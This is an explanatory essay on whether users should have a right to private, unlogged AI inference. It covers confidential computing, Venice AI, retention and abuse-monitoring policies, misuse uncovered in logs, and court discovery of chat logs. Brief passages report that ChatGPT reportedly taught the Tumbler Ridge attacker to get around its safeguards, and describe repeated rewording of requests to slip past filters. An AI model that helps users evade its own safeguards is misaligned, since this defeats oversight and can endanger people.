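# Should users have a right to private, unlogged AI inference?

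## What is private AI inference, and why do its advocates call it a right?

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce an answer to a prompt. Most people use services such as ChatGPT or Claude, where a company computes the reply in a data centre and can usually read the exchange and keep a copy. Private inference is set up so that the company running the model cannot read or keep the conversation. Several entrepreneurs, many of them from the cryptocurrency business, say people have a right to it. The most prominent is Erik Voorhees, who runs the chatbot company Venice AI. He also wants AI that answers without a company's content filters.

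### The path of a prompt

A nurse who suspects that she gave a patient the wrong dose last night might ask a chatbot what to do before she tells anyone. She could lose her job over the question, or it could turn up in a lawsuit. The app may save it in a history that anyone who unlocks her phone can open. Her phone encrypts the question before sending it, so her internet provider can see that she is contacting an AI service and little else. Software on the company's servers then decrypts the question, ties it to her account and often runs it through a filter, a smaller program that looks for forbidden requests and may block them. The question then goes to the model, which needs the actual words to work on. The answer comes back the same way, perhaps through another filter.

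The company usually saves the question and the answer in a chat log. Retention is how long the company keeps such logs, and under what conditions. Employees or automated systems may search conversations for forbidden or dangerous use, which is called abuse monitoring. Providers promise some business customers zero data retention (ZDR), which means they do not keep prompts and answers after processing a request. But the words still pass in readable form through machines the provider controls, and outsiders cannot see whether it has kept its promise.

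The nurse has two firmer options. She could use an open-weight model, one whose parameters she can download and run on her own hardware, so that no provider sees the prompt, but she would be limited to models her computer can run. Or she could use a hosted model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that shields running code and data from the machine's owner. Engineers call this confidential computing. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the prompt travels encrypted to the protected machine, perhaps through a reseller, and only the code inside can read it. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the running code. Her app can check the certificate before it sends anything, and an auditor can compare it with the fingerprints of the published source code. Somebody still has to read that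 code, because a TEE could also run a program that copies every prompt to a disk.

Small companies such as Venice, NEAR AI and Phala have used this technology to set themselves apart. The large laboratories are now interested too. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, after it and Anthropic had both published white papers on the subject.

### Four rights under one name

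A "right to private AI" could give the nurse any of four things, and they bind different people.

The right could mean the freedom to offer and use unlogged AI. Governments then could not ban such services or require them to keep records or identify their users. Companies that already keep logs could continue to do so. The nurse would benefit only if she knew about an unlogged service and chose it.

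The right could also mean that providers must not keep chats. This would apply to every provider, including those whose customers like to reread old chats, so a workable rule would need an exception for people who ask for a history. The ban would also remove much of the material that abuse monitoring relies on.

Protection against forced disclosure, by contrast, lets a company keep logs but limits who can compel it to hand them over. One example is the proposed "AI privilege", modelled on the protection for talks with doctors and lawyers. It would help the nurse in court, but it would not protect the logs from a hacker or a curious employee.

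Last, the right could require companies to offer privacy that users can verify, by attestation or some later method. The nurse could decline it, but the company would still have to offer it and show that it worked. This version is the most technically demanding. Voorhees discussed "provable privacy" in a 2026 interview, and the show notes of Unchained's *The Chopping Block* describe it as a Sisyphean challenge.

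### Stored chats as a target

Voorhees founded the cryptocurrency exchange ShapeShift. When Venice launched in May 2024, he and Teana Baker-Taylor, then its chief operating officer, told the podcast Unchained that AI companies were creating honeypots, stores of personal history that attract hackers. To avoid this, Venice keeps conversations on the user's own device. SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026) summarizes the company's reasoning that without a central store, there is nothing to breach, subpoena or sell. Jesse Proudman, Venice's co-founder and chief technology officer, says a stored chat can be exposed through a breach, a disgruntled employee, a subpoena or a change in government policy.

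These dangers are real. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), a court order required the company to keep consumer chats indefinitely for part of 2025. That obligation ended on September 26. Prompts also leak. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts sent to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Miller recounts that OpenRouter, which passes prompts on to many such providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference, so a "private" label is weak evidence by itself that a service keeps prompts private.

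Keeping no logs also protects past prompts better than future ones. A thief who breaks in tonight finds no record of what the nurse asked last month. But if the company can read prompts as they arrive, a dishonest employee can too, and the company can start recording them tomorrow under a new policy or a new owner. Proudman's own list includes a change of policy, and a promise not to store prompts protects against that much less than a system in which the company cannot read them in the first place.

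Proudman and Venice's head of strategy went on the crypto podcast Bankless in June 2026 to explain how the company plans to compete. Bankless' write-up, *Venice's Plan to Take on OpenAI*, argues that a lab that trains its own models benefits from keeping what users type, but that Venice has no reason to do so because it passes prompts to models made by others.

A dispute in September 2026 illustrated that worry. OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working on closely related questions. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learned about from their work, and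 whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could have played a role. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted at length on his blog, OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its public release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. OpenAI admitted that it started work after hearing a rumour. It also said it could not rule out, though it thought it unlikely, that "de-identified data" from the two men's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

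No evidence has shown that their material reached the proof, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the two approaches appeared to be different. Still, OpenAI's safeguards have limits. Before it trains on ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI separates them from user accounts and filters out identifying information. This protects people with embarrassing secrets but does little for a mathematician whose secret is an idea, since the idea is just as valuable without a name on it. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and personal users can opt out, but both groups have to take the company's word for it. Private inference would have given Buckmaster something he could check.

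### Thought, filters and permission

Voorhees's case goes beyond data security. He describes Venice's mission as protecting intelligence "from mass surveillance and censorship", and SiliconANGLE reports that he thinks surveillance of users' thoughts is becoming the industry's defining risk, ahead of job losses or the power of the models. Unchained listed an essay titled *The Separation of Mind and State* beside the launch announcement.

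A search query is a few words long, while a conversation with a chatbot can record a person's whole train of thought, including the options they considered and dropped. David Hoffman, a host of Bankless, writes in *What the Cypherpunks Saw Coming* (Hoffman 2026) that AI is increasingly the first reader of every idea he has. If people expect a second reader, some of them will not write the thought down, and may not finish thinking it. The harm then comes from what users believe about the service, whether or not anyone ever opens the log. On this argument, users need privacy they can verify, because a promise they don't trust will not make them more candid.

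Some advocates have a separate complaint about company filters. On Unchained, Voorhees and Baker-Taylor cited models that refused to create images of white people, and the risk that companies would censor their models to please the Chinese government and get into its market. In *The Future of AI*, a talk at an Ethereum conference, Baker-Taylor (2024) objected to any entity, public or private, becoming the arbiter of truth. Venice responds by offering uncensored models, which have few or no built-in refusals or content filters. Removing filters does not make a model neutral, because somebody chose the training data and decided which answers to reward, and those choices remain in the parameters. Uncensored models do give people a choice among makers, which is a reasonable response to monopoly but does little to address bias.

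Voorhees also brought from Bitcoin the ideal of tools that nobody needs permission to use. A person can send bitcoin without a bank's approval, and Hoffman wants the same for AI. He points out that anyone who holds one of Venice's two crypto tokens can claim computing time through its programming interface without signing up or proving who they are. The claimant need not be human. He traces the idea to the cypherpunks, programmers of the 1990s who held that people must build privacy for themselves because no institution will grant it. His best point is that if people have to select privacy as an extra, selecting it makes them look as if they have something to hide, just as a single envelope among postcards looks suspicious. If all mail came in envelopes, none would stand out. Hoffman means this as praise for Venice, but taken seriously, it is an argument for changing what ChatGPT does by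 default, because people who choose a niche service for its privacy still stand out.

### What Venice has to gain

Venice raised its first outside money in July 2026, in a $65 million round led by the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, according to The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026). Investors received 8.98% of the equity, 1.5 million of Venice's VVV tokens, and warrants to buy 5 million more over eight years for about $66.5 million. Venice holds more than 30 million of the just over 80 million VVV in supply. It spends part of its revenue buying tokens back and destroying them, which makes the rest scarcer. VVV's price had risen by more than 700% in 2026 by the time of the deal.

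When a story about leaked chats leads someone to leave ChatGPT for Venice, the company gains from both the subscription and the token. Voorhees can have this interest and still be sincere, since he was campaigning for financial privacy long before. But the interest fits one version of the right better than the others. Venice needs unlogged AI to stay legal, while a rule requiring every provider to delete its chats or offer verifiable privacy would give Venice's largest competitors its main selling point.

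Some of the friendliest coverage comes from people with a financial interest. The Bankless team discloses that it holds crypto assets. Two of the four regular hosts who interviewed Voorhees on *The Chopping Block* are partners at Dragonfly, which later led the funding round. Hoffman warned that the large laboratories serve users now and will answer to shareholders later, and since July that warning has applied to Venice as well.

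### Other routes, and a different worry

Other people in crypto would rather not depend on a company at all. In 2024 Voorhees intended Venice to eventually run on Morpheus, a network that pools computing power from many owners, or something like it. Hoffman, writing in May 2026, credits Venice's privacy to NEAR AI Cloud, which runs prompts in confidential-computing enclaves on third parties' machines. He concedes, though, that Venice has centralized operators and is not a true protocol. Venice plans to spend the new money on its own first data centre, which may well be good business but moves it further from running on a network with no owner.

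In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and Davide Crapis proposed a way to pay for AI requests anonymously. Users would deposit money once, then attach to each request a cryptographic proof that it is paid for. The provider could not tell which depositor had sent a request, or whether two requests came from the same person, but it could still read the requests. This anonymity is enough for many questions, but if the nurse names her ward and the date, she has identified herself.

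At the SXSW conference in March 2025, Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messenger Signal, raised a worry about AI agents that neither anonymity nor a TEE would settle. An agent that finds a concert, buys the tickets and tells your friends needs access to your browser, credit card, calendar and messages. That requires something close to full control of the device, and the agent reads messages after the messenger has decrypted them, which the friends at the other end never agreed to. Private inference could stop the company in the data centre from reading what the agent sends there, but it would not reduce what the agent can see or what an attacker who tricks the agent can take. Her objection applies directly to Venice, since Voorhees hopes to serve "several billion AI agents".

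### Private and uncensored are separate properties

Venice sells privacy and freedom from filters as one package, but neither requires the other. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents will still refuse them inside a TEE, with no human reading the exchange, and a company can remove all of a model's refusals while logging every word its customers type. The Block notes that Venice's users choose among models with different levels of moderation and different privacy settings. The choices include closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which Venice reaches on the user's behalf without passing on a name. A user who picks one of these gets anonymity, but also gets the refusals its maker trained into it.

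Private inference and uncensored models need separate arguments. Breaches, subpoenas and the privacy of thought are reasons for private inference, whether the model is cautious or permissive. Distrust of filters is a reason for uncensored models, regardless of who keeps the logs. A government could therefore accept the case for privacy and reject the case for uncensored models. Venice itself concedes that its lighter guardrails raise questions about misuse, and says that it builds in some safeguards against illegal activity. It has 3.5 million registered users, but we can't tell from that figure how many came for privacy and how many for the missing filters, so it doesn't prove that the public wants privacy, though it is sometimes cited as proof.

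## Why do AI companies and some governments keep records of chats?

AI companies keep chats partly so that users can reread them and partly to train new models. Users can usually opt out of both, but they usually can't stop a company from keeping a copy to catch misuse. A strong right to private inference would prevent companies from keeping that copy.

### From a flag to the police

Abuse monitoring starts with software because there are too many chats for a company's staff to read them all. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company uses classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories, to detect signs of violence and other forbidden uses. It also uses hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. When one of these tools flags an exchange, a trained reviewer reads it along with the surrounding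 conversation and the account's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, send the case on for closer investigation, or find a violation. If there is a violation, OpenAI may ban the account and any others the user holds, and the user can appeal. If the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

Companies need human reviewers because even an accurate filter for rare threats flags mostly innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them are planning an attack. A filter catches all 500 but also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others, which is about 50,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every attacker. The nurse who gave the wrong dose could easily be among them, because her question looks much like a poisoner's. A reviewer can probably tell the difference by reading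 the rest of the conversation, but that means a stranger reads her confession.

The law gives companies less discretion over child sexual abuse material. US providers must report apparent material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know of it, though they don't have to search for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. A company that cannot read what its users send would comply with the law while having very little to report. Hash matching only requires access to a file as it arrives, so it would still work if companies were banned from keeping chats, but not if a system stopped them from reading those chats.

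### How long consumer chats last

The retention periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

| Service | Saved chats | What can outlast deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Chats already separated from the account; anything OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons |
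| Claude | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats, up to 2 years; their safety scores, up to 7 years; de-identified training data, up to 5 years if the user allowed training |
| Gemini | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years, disconnected from the account |

Some AI companies also keep copies of temporary chats, which never appear in the user's history. OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps them for 72 hours, and does the same with chats from people who turn off its Keep Activity setting. Neither company explains why its safety work requires that length of time. A court order can override any of these periods, as one did for OpenAI in 2025.

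An automated flag alone is enough for Anthropic to keep a Claude chat longer. If the software wrongly flags the nurse's question as a murder plot, Anthropic may keep her words for two years and the score the software gave them for seven years.

### Anthropic's rule for its strongest models

Anthropic normally deletes what business customers send through its programming interface within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, but some customers had agreed on zero data retention instead. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic withdrew that option for its Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Prompts and answers for these models are now kept for 30 days, even when a customer uses them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026).

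Anthropic says it keeps records of chats because some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when a person rewords the same forbidden request hundreds of times until one version gets through. If a filter stops 99.5% of such attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot detect the repetition. This example doesn't quite justify keeping the text, though, because a count of the person's blocked requests would also reveal the repetition.

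The harder cases are those where nothing gets blocked. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described one to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might ask either question in the course of normal work, so a person or program needs access to both conversations to notice that they may be connected.

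The best argument for monitoring even customers whom nobody suspects, such as banks and hospitals, is that criminals steal access from them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who stole companies' keys to AI services and used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. Requests sent with a stolen key appear to come from the customer who owns it.

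Under the rule, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic gives no maximum period for either exception. Eligible customers can add encryption keys that they manage themselves and audit logs that show who has had access. Customers without these extras have to trust Anthropic to keep to the limits, as they had to trust it with ZDR.

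Anthropic expected to lose business over its retention rule. In a risk report quoted by Axios, it predicted that the rule would be unpopular but called it essential, which is some evidence that the company believes its own argument. In a later blog post quoted by The Stack, Anthropic acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found retention difficult. It has since softened the rule for eligible organizations.

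### What the logs revealed

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign. The Russian operators ran a sham think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* that OpenAI worked out who was in charge from internal reports about wages, hiring and firing, which the operators had written with ChatGPT. Outside observers and local staff would have had little reason to write such reports, and no content filter would block a report about wages.

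The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI grades such campaigns for impact from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Iranian campaign a 4 and the Russian one a 5. One fake audio clip from the Russian campaign, about an imminent water shutoff in La Paz, spread far enough that the Bolivian government had to deny it.

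The bans came late, since the first Iranian article that OpenAI found dates from July 2025 and the last from October 2026, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). OpenAI also said that the Russian and Iranian campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, though some of the work had become easier. Being exposed probably hurt the operators more than losing ChatGPT, which probably only made their work less convenient, and OpenAI needed the records to expose them.

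Stored chats can help AI companies detect misuse that refusals alone would miss. In a case from February 2026, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, which required no stored chats. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. Because those chats were stored, OpenAI could use the reports to infer a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

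Anthropic's results are similarly mixed. In June 2026 it banned an account that was building a commercial platform to spy on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf, before the platform was running, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). It also disrupted a Russian espionage group, but only after the group had used AI to extract and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic counted more than 20 organizations among the group's targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

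Records do sometimes expose serious wrongdoing, but nobody outside the companies can tell how often. The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its own "aren't typical misuse". Some of the published cases also suit the company's interests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes Chinese accounts that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills and spread false claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI's description of the accounts may well be accurate, but it had an obvious stake in the subject. All such reports leave out misuse that nobody detected, and neither company reports how often it prevents harm. The published cases rarely show whether a banned user gave up or opened an account somewhere else.

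Anthropic's September report also gives little direct support to its June rule. Only one case in it involved the Mythos-class models that the rule covers. That case was illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on Claude's answers without permission, and it concerns Anthropic's commercial interests at least as much as public safety. The rule is a precaution so far, whether the stronger models' safeguards prevented other misuse or Anthropic missed it.

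### The Tumbler Ridge account

Canadian police say an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) reports that five of the dead were pupils at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. They considered referring it to the police, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI's threshold then required. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would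 have referred the first account to the police under its newer criteria.

Some OpenAI employees had apparently seen signs of possible real-world violence at the time and urged the company's leaders to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI*. In September 2026, Mother Jones published what it says were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, without disclosing its sources. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that, by Mother Jones's account, the chatbot taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards.

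OpenAI's monitoring identified the attacker in June 2025, eight months before the attack, which would have been impossible if the company could not read the chats. This did not prevent the attack. OpenAI had the records it needed, but it misjudged them and let the banned user back in. Nobody knows whether a police visit would have stopped the attack.

OpenAI has decided to refer more users to the police, and no longer requires that a user mention a target, a means and a time before it does so. This should catch more dangerous people, but police will also visit some users who were venting or writing fiction. O'Leary doesn't estimate how many people will fall into either group. The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC wants enforceable duties in place of voluntary promises. A statutory duty would at least make the threshold public, but legislators would have to decide how it applies to a company that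 cannot read its users' chats. Without an exception for such companies, a duty to detect threats would amount to a ban on private inference.

Lawsuits may discourage companies from keeping chats, because a company that cannot see a warning cannot be accused of failing to report it. OpenAI faces multiple lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026).

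### If anyone can download a model

A determined wrongdoer can avoid logging by running an open-weight model on a private machine. Some safety researchers conclude that logging hosted chats is pointless, because it catches careless users and burdens innocent ones while serious wrongdoers work offline. Others reply that the strongest models are closed and some months ahead of any that people can download, so monitoring them gives defenders time to prepare. If the lag were six months, a dangerous ability that appeared in a monitored model in June would be in downloadable models by December.

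Sceptics can point out that most known misuse does not need the newest model. Apart from the distillation case, everything in Anthropic's September report involved its weaker models, and downloadable models will soon be about as capable as those. Attack methods also spread quickly. In November 2025 Anthropic described a largely automated hacking campaign that it suspected was state-sponsored. By September 2026 it had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and free software now reproduces much of it. Attackers also use different companies' models at different stages, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, so one provider's logs may record only part of an operation.

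On the other hand, people with strong reasons to hide still use hosted models. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the Russian propagandists disguised their location to use ChatGPT, though they could have run an open-weight model on their own computers. They presumably found ChatGPT better or more convenient, and using it exposed them. These cases show that logging catches more than amateurs, but we can't tell from them what share of serious operators it catches, because those who ran models offline don't appear in any company's report.

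The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so most people who want to use one must rent it from a host, which may or may not keep logs (Venice does not). Unlogged hosting therefore adds to the risk from downloadable models, because it lets people use strong models without the hardware or skill to run them. How much it adds depends on how many would-be attackers lack that hardware and skill, and nobody has a good estimate.

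### Identification and logs by law in China

China requires AI providers by law to keep some records. Its Provisions on deep synthesis, in force since January 2023, cover software that generates text, images, sound or video. Providers must verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card number, and may not let unverified users publish through the service. They must also review what users enter and what the system produces, keep the related network logs, and report illegal content to the authorities. The Cybersecurity Law requires them to keep network logs for at least six months. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must take steps such as a warning, a restriction or a suspension, keep the relevant records and report the matter.

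None of these texts clearly requires providers to store every conversation in full. The six-month minimum applies to logs of network operation and security events, which need not contain prompts. The Interim Measures forbid providers to collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep prompts that identify a user. They also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a model that someone runs privately at home. But the privacy clauses protect users from the company far more than from the state, because the company has to report to the state.

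The procedure of reviewing, restricting and reporting is close to OpenAI's. The large differences are that users cannot stay anonymous and that the forbidden content includes incitement to subvert state power. A nurse in Shanghai could probably ask about a wrong dose without much worry, but she would have to think harder before asking how to publicize an outbreak that her hospital was hiding. Chinese authorities already search public posts for people like her. Axios reports that the government used Claude to rate how politically sensitive social media posts were and to pick possible targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring. Chat logs would be more useful for this than posts, because people tell chatbots things they would never publish.

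## Who can demand a user's chats, and would an "AI privilege" stop them?

In the United States, police, prosecutors and the other side in a civil lawsuit can obtain chats. The largest demand so far came from newspapers that sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles. The New York Times sued in 2023, and the courts later grouped its case with suits by other news organizations and authors.

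### The order to keep deleted chats

A preservation order requires a company to keep evidence but doesn't give anyone access to it. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence in the case, refused to make OpenAI preserve every log. She asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would do this without a court order, and the newspapers had told her that OpenAI was deleting a significant number of chats. Her *Order* (Wang, 2025) of May 13 directed OpenAI to keep and separate all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

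OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she declined within days. She thought it was too early to weigh the burden against the need, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan's *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI then took its objection to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, who rejected it on June 26. He reasoned that it was a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Some people probably do, but the order also covered the nurse who asked about a wrong dose, and she would have had another reason to delete her question.

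In October the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve chats as of September 26, 2025, and Wang approved. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside and keep preserving chats from certain listed accounts. A user who deleted a chat that July could not be sure it was gone by winter. OpenAI told business customers with zero data retention that the order did not affect them, which supports Voorhees's argument that chats are safest when nobody logs them.

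### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers and OpenAI separately disputed which chats OpenAI had to disclose. The newspapers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, from which OpenAI would strip names and other identifying details. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search that sample and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. The newspapers wanted the whole sample, and in November Wang agreed with them.

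OpenAI (2025) objected that removing names does not make a conversation harmless. Its software was designed to remove identifying details, but would leave in a description of someone's finances or immigration status. The users had no part in the case and no chance to object. OpenAI also pointed out that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own chats with OpenAI's models, which contained the same sort of private material. The newspapers and their expert had estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were specifically relevant to their claims, or 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million.

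Wang thought the rest of the chats mattered too, because OpenAI's defence is fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. How people generally use ChatGPT bears on whether it competes with newspapers, so even a chat about something else can be evidence. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) adds that OpenAI's alternative is hard to trust in practice, because if one side runs the search, the other cannot check what it missed.

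Wang called users' privacy interests "sincere" but found three safeguards sufficient: OpenAI would disclose 20 million of its tens of billions of chats, it would de-identify them, and a protective order limited what the plaintiffs could do with them. Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026, holding that no authority required her to choose the least burdensome method. OpenAI had relied on a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein found the privacy interests weaker here because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI (quoted in Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*).

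The protective order is the best of the three safeguards, since the plaintiffs' lawyers have no use for the nurse's confession and may not publish it. De-identification is weaker because it would remove her name but might leave the drug, the dose and what happened to the patient, which a colleague could recognize. The limit on the number of logs did not last long. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more, from before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

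Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that if OpenAI really cared about privacy, it would not collect all this data. That is a fair reply to OpenAI's complaint about the 20 million chats, which came from an archive it had built for its own reasons, but it is less fair about the May order, which made OpenAI keep chats it was trying to delete.

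### How chats usually reach a court

Most people will never face a demand like the newspapers'. The Washington Post investigation *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years. This is surely an undercount, because police and lawyers don't have to show a court everything they collect. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests, more than four times as many as a year earlier. That is still a tiny share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

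In many of the 12 cases, the chats came from the user's own device. Police in Missouri suspected a student, Ryan Schaefer, of damaging 17 cars, and he let them search his phone. On the night of the damage, he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. He later pleaded guilty. In Michigan, a tire salesman's former employer was suing him, and his lawyer volunteered a search of his devices. The employer found that he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted, and a judge made him pay some of the employer's legal fees.

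Private inference would not have protected either man. Venice's practice of storing chats only on the user's device would not have helped either, since an officer holding the unlocked phone could read them. Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* notes that employers manage work accounts, and that Anthropic gives some administrators tools to see chats. If the nurse used the hospital's account, the hospital might not need a subpoena to read the chats.

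### What Altman proposed

Sam Altman has asked for legal protection that would keep chats out of court. In a September 2025 blog post quoted in Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, he wrote that when people talk to a doctor or lawyer, "it's in society's best interest for that information to be privileged", and that "the same level of protection needs to apply to conversations with AI".

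A privilege is a right to keep a communication out of legal proceedings, even when it is relevant and true. It belongs to the client or patient, and the lawyer or doctor generally cannot give it up for them. It covers what was said in confidence to get help, but not the underlying facts. If the nurse tells her lawyer about the wrong dose, nobody can make the lawyer repeat it, but the hospital can still produce the medication chart and question her about the dose. A person usually loses the protection by showing the conversation to outsiders or by seeking advice in order to commit a crime. Many courts and states also make exceptions for threats of violence and for patients who sue over their own mental condition.

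These exceptions would apply to several of the Post's cases. A teenager known in court papers as R.K.C. sued four social media companies, arguing that their apps had caused him years of mental health problems, and the defence lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations into the public record. In most US courts, a patient who brings such a claim cannot withhold even his therapist's notes on the condition at issue. In Florida, OpenAI reported Darren Zhou to the FBI after he repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his ex-girlfriend, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026. A privilege with the usual exception for threats would not have helped him, and few people would want it to. Schaefer and the salesman had given the other side access to their devices.

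A privilege might have mattered more in the New York Times case. OpenAI could not have waived it for 20 million absent people, and someone would have had to sort the privileged chats from the rest before disclosure.

But a privilege alone would leave OpenAI free to store the nurse's chat, have a reviewer read it and train on it. Doctors and lawyers also owe a separate duty of confidentiality, which applies outside court and forbids them to share patients' or clients' information for their own purposes. Altman's comparison is much more attractive if it includes this duty, which would also limit what OpenAI itself could do with chats.

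In another lawsuit, a ChatGPT user alleges that OpenAI wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. OpenAI replied in August 2026 that she had consented to terms and a privacy policy saying that prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). This may be a good defence under contract law, but it is awkward for a company that wants courts to treat the same prompts as confidential, because a judge had already used similar words in Anthropic's policy against a user.

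### Heppner and the rulings that followed

That user was Bradley Heppner, a financial executive. After he learned that federal prosecutors were investigating him for fraud, he used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents with a search warrant seized about 31 of these documents. Heppner claimed that attorney–client privilege and the work-product doctrine protected them. The privilege covers confidential talks with a lawyer to get legal advice. The doctrine shields material that people prepare for a lawsuit, so that their opponents cannot read their strategy.

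Rakoff (2026), in *Memorandum*, rejected Heppner's claims of attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. Claude is not a lawyer, and that alone defeated the privilege claim. Rakoff added that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. He also found that Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice, since his lawyers had not told him to use it and Claude disclaims giving such advice. If they had told him to, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. He denied work-product protection because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time. Heppner's trial ended in convictions in May.

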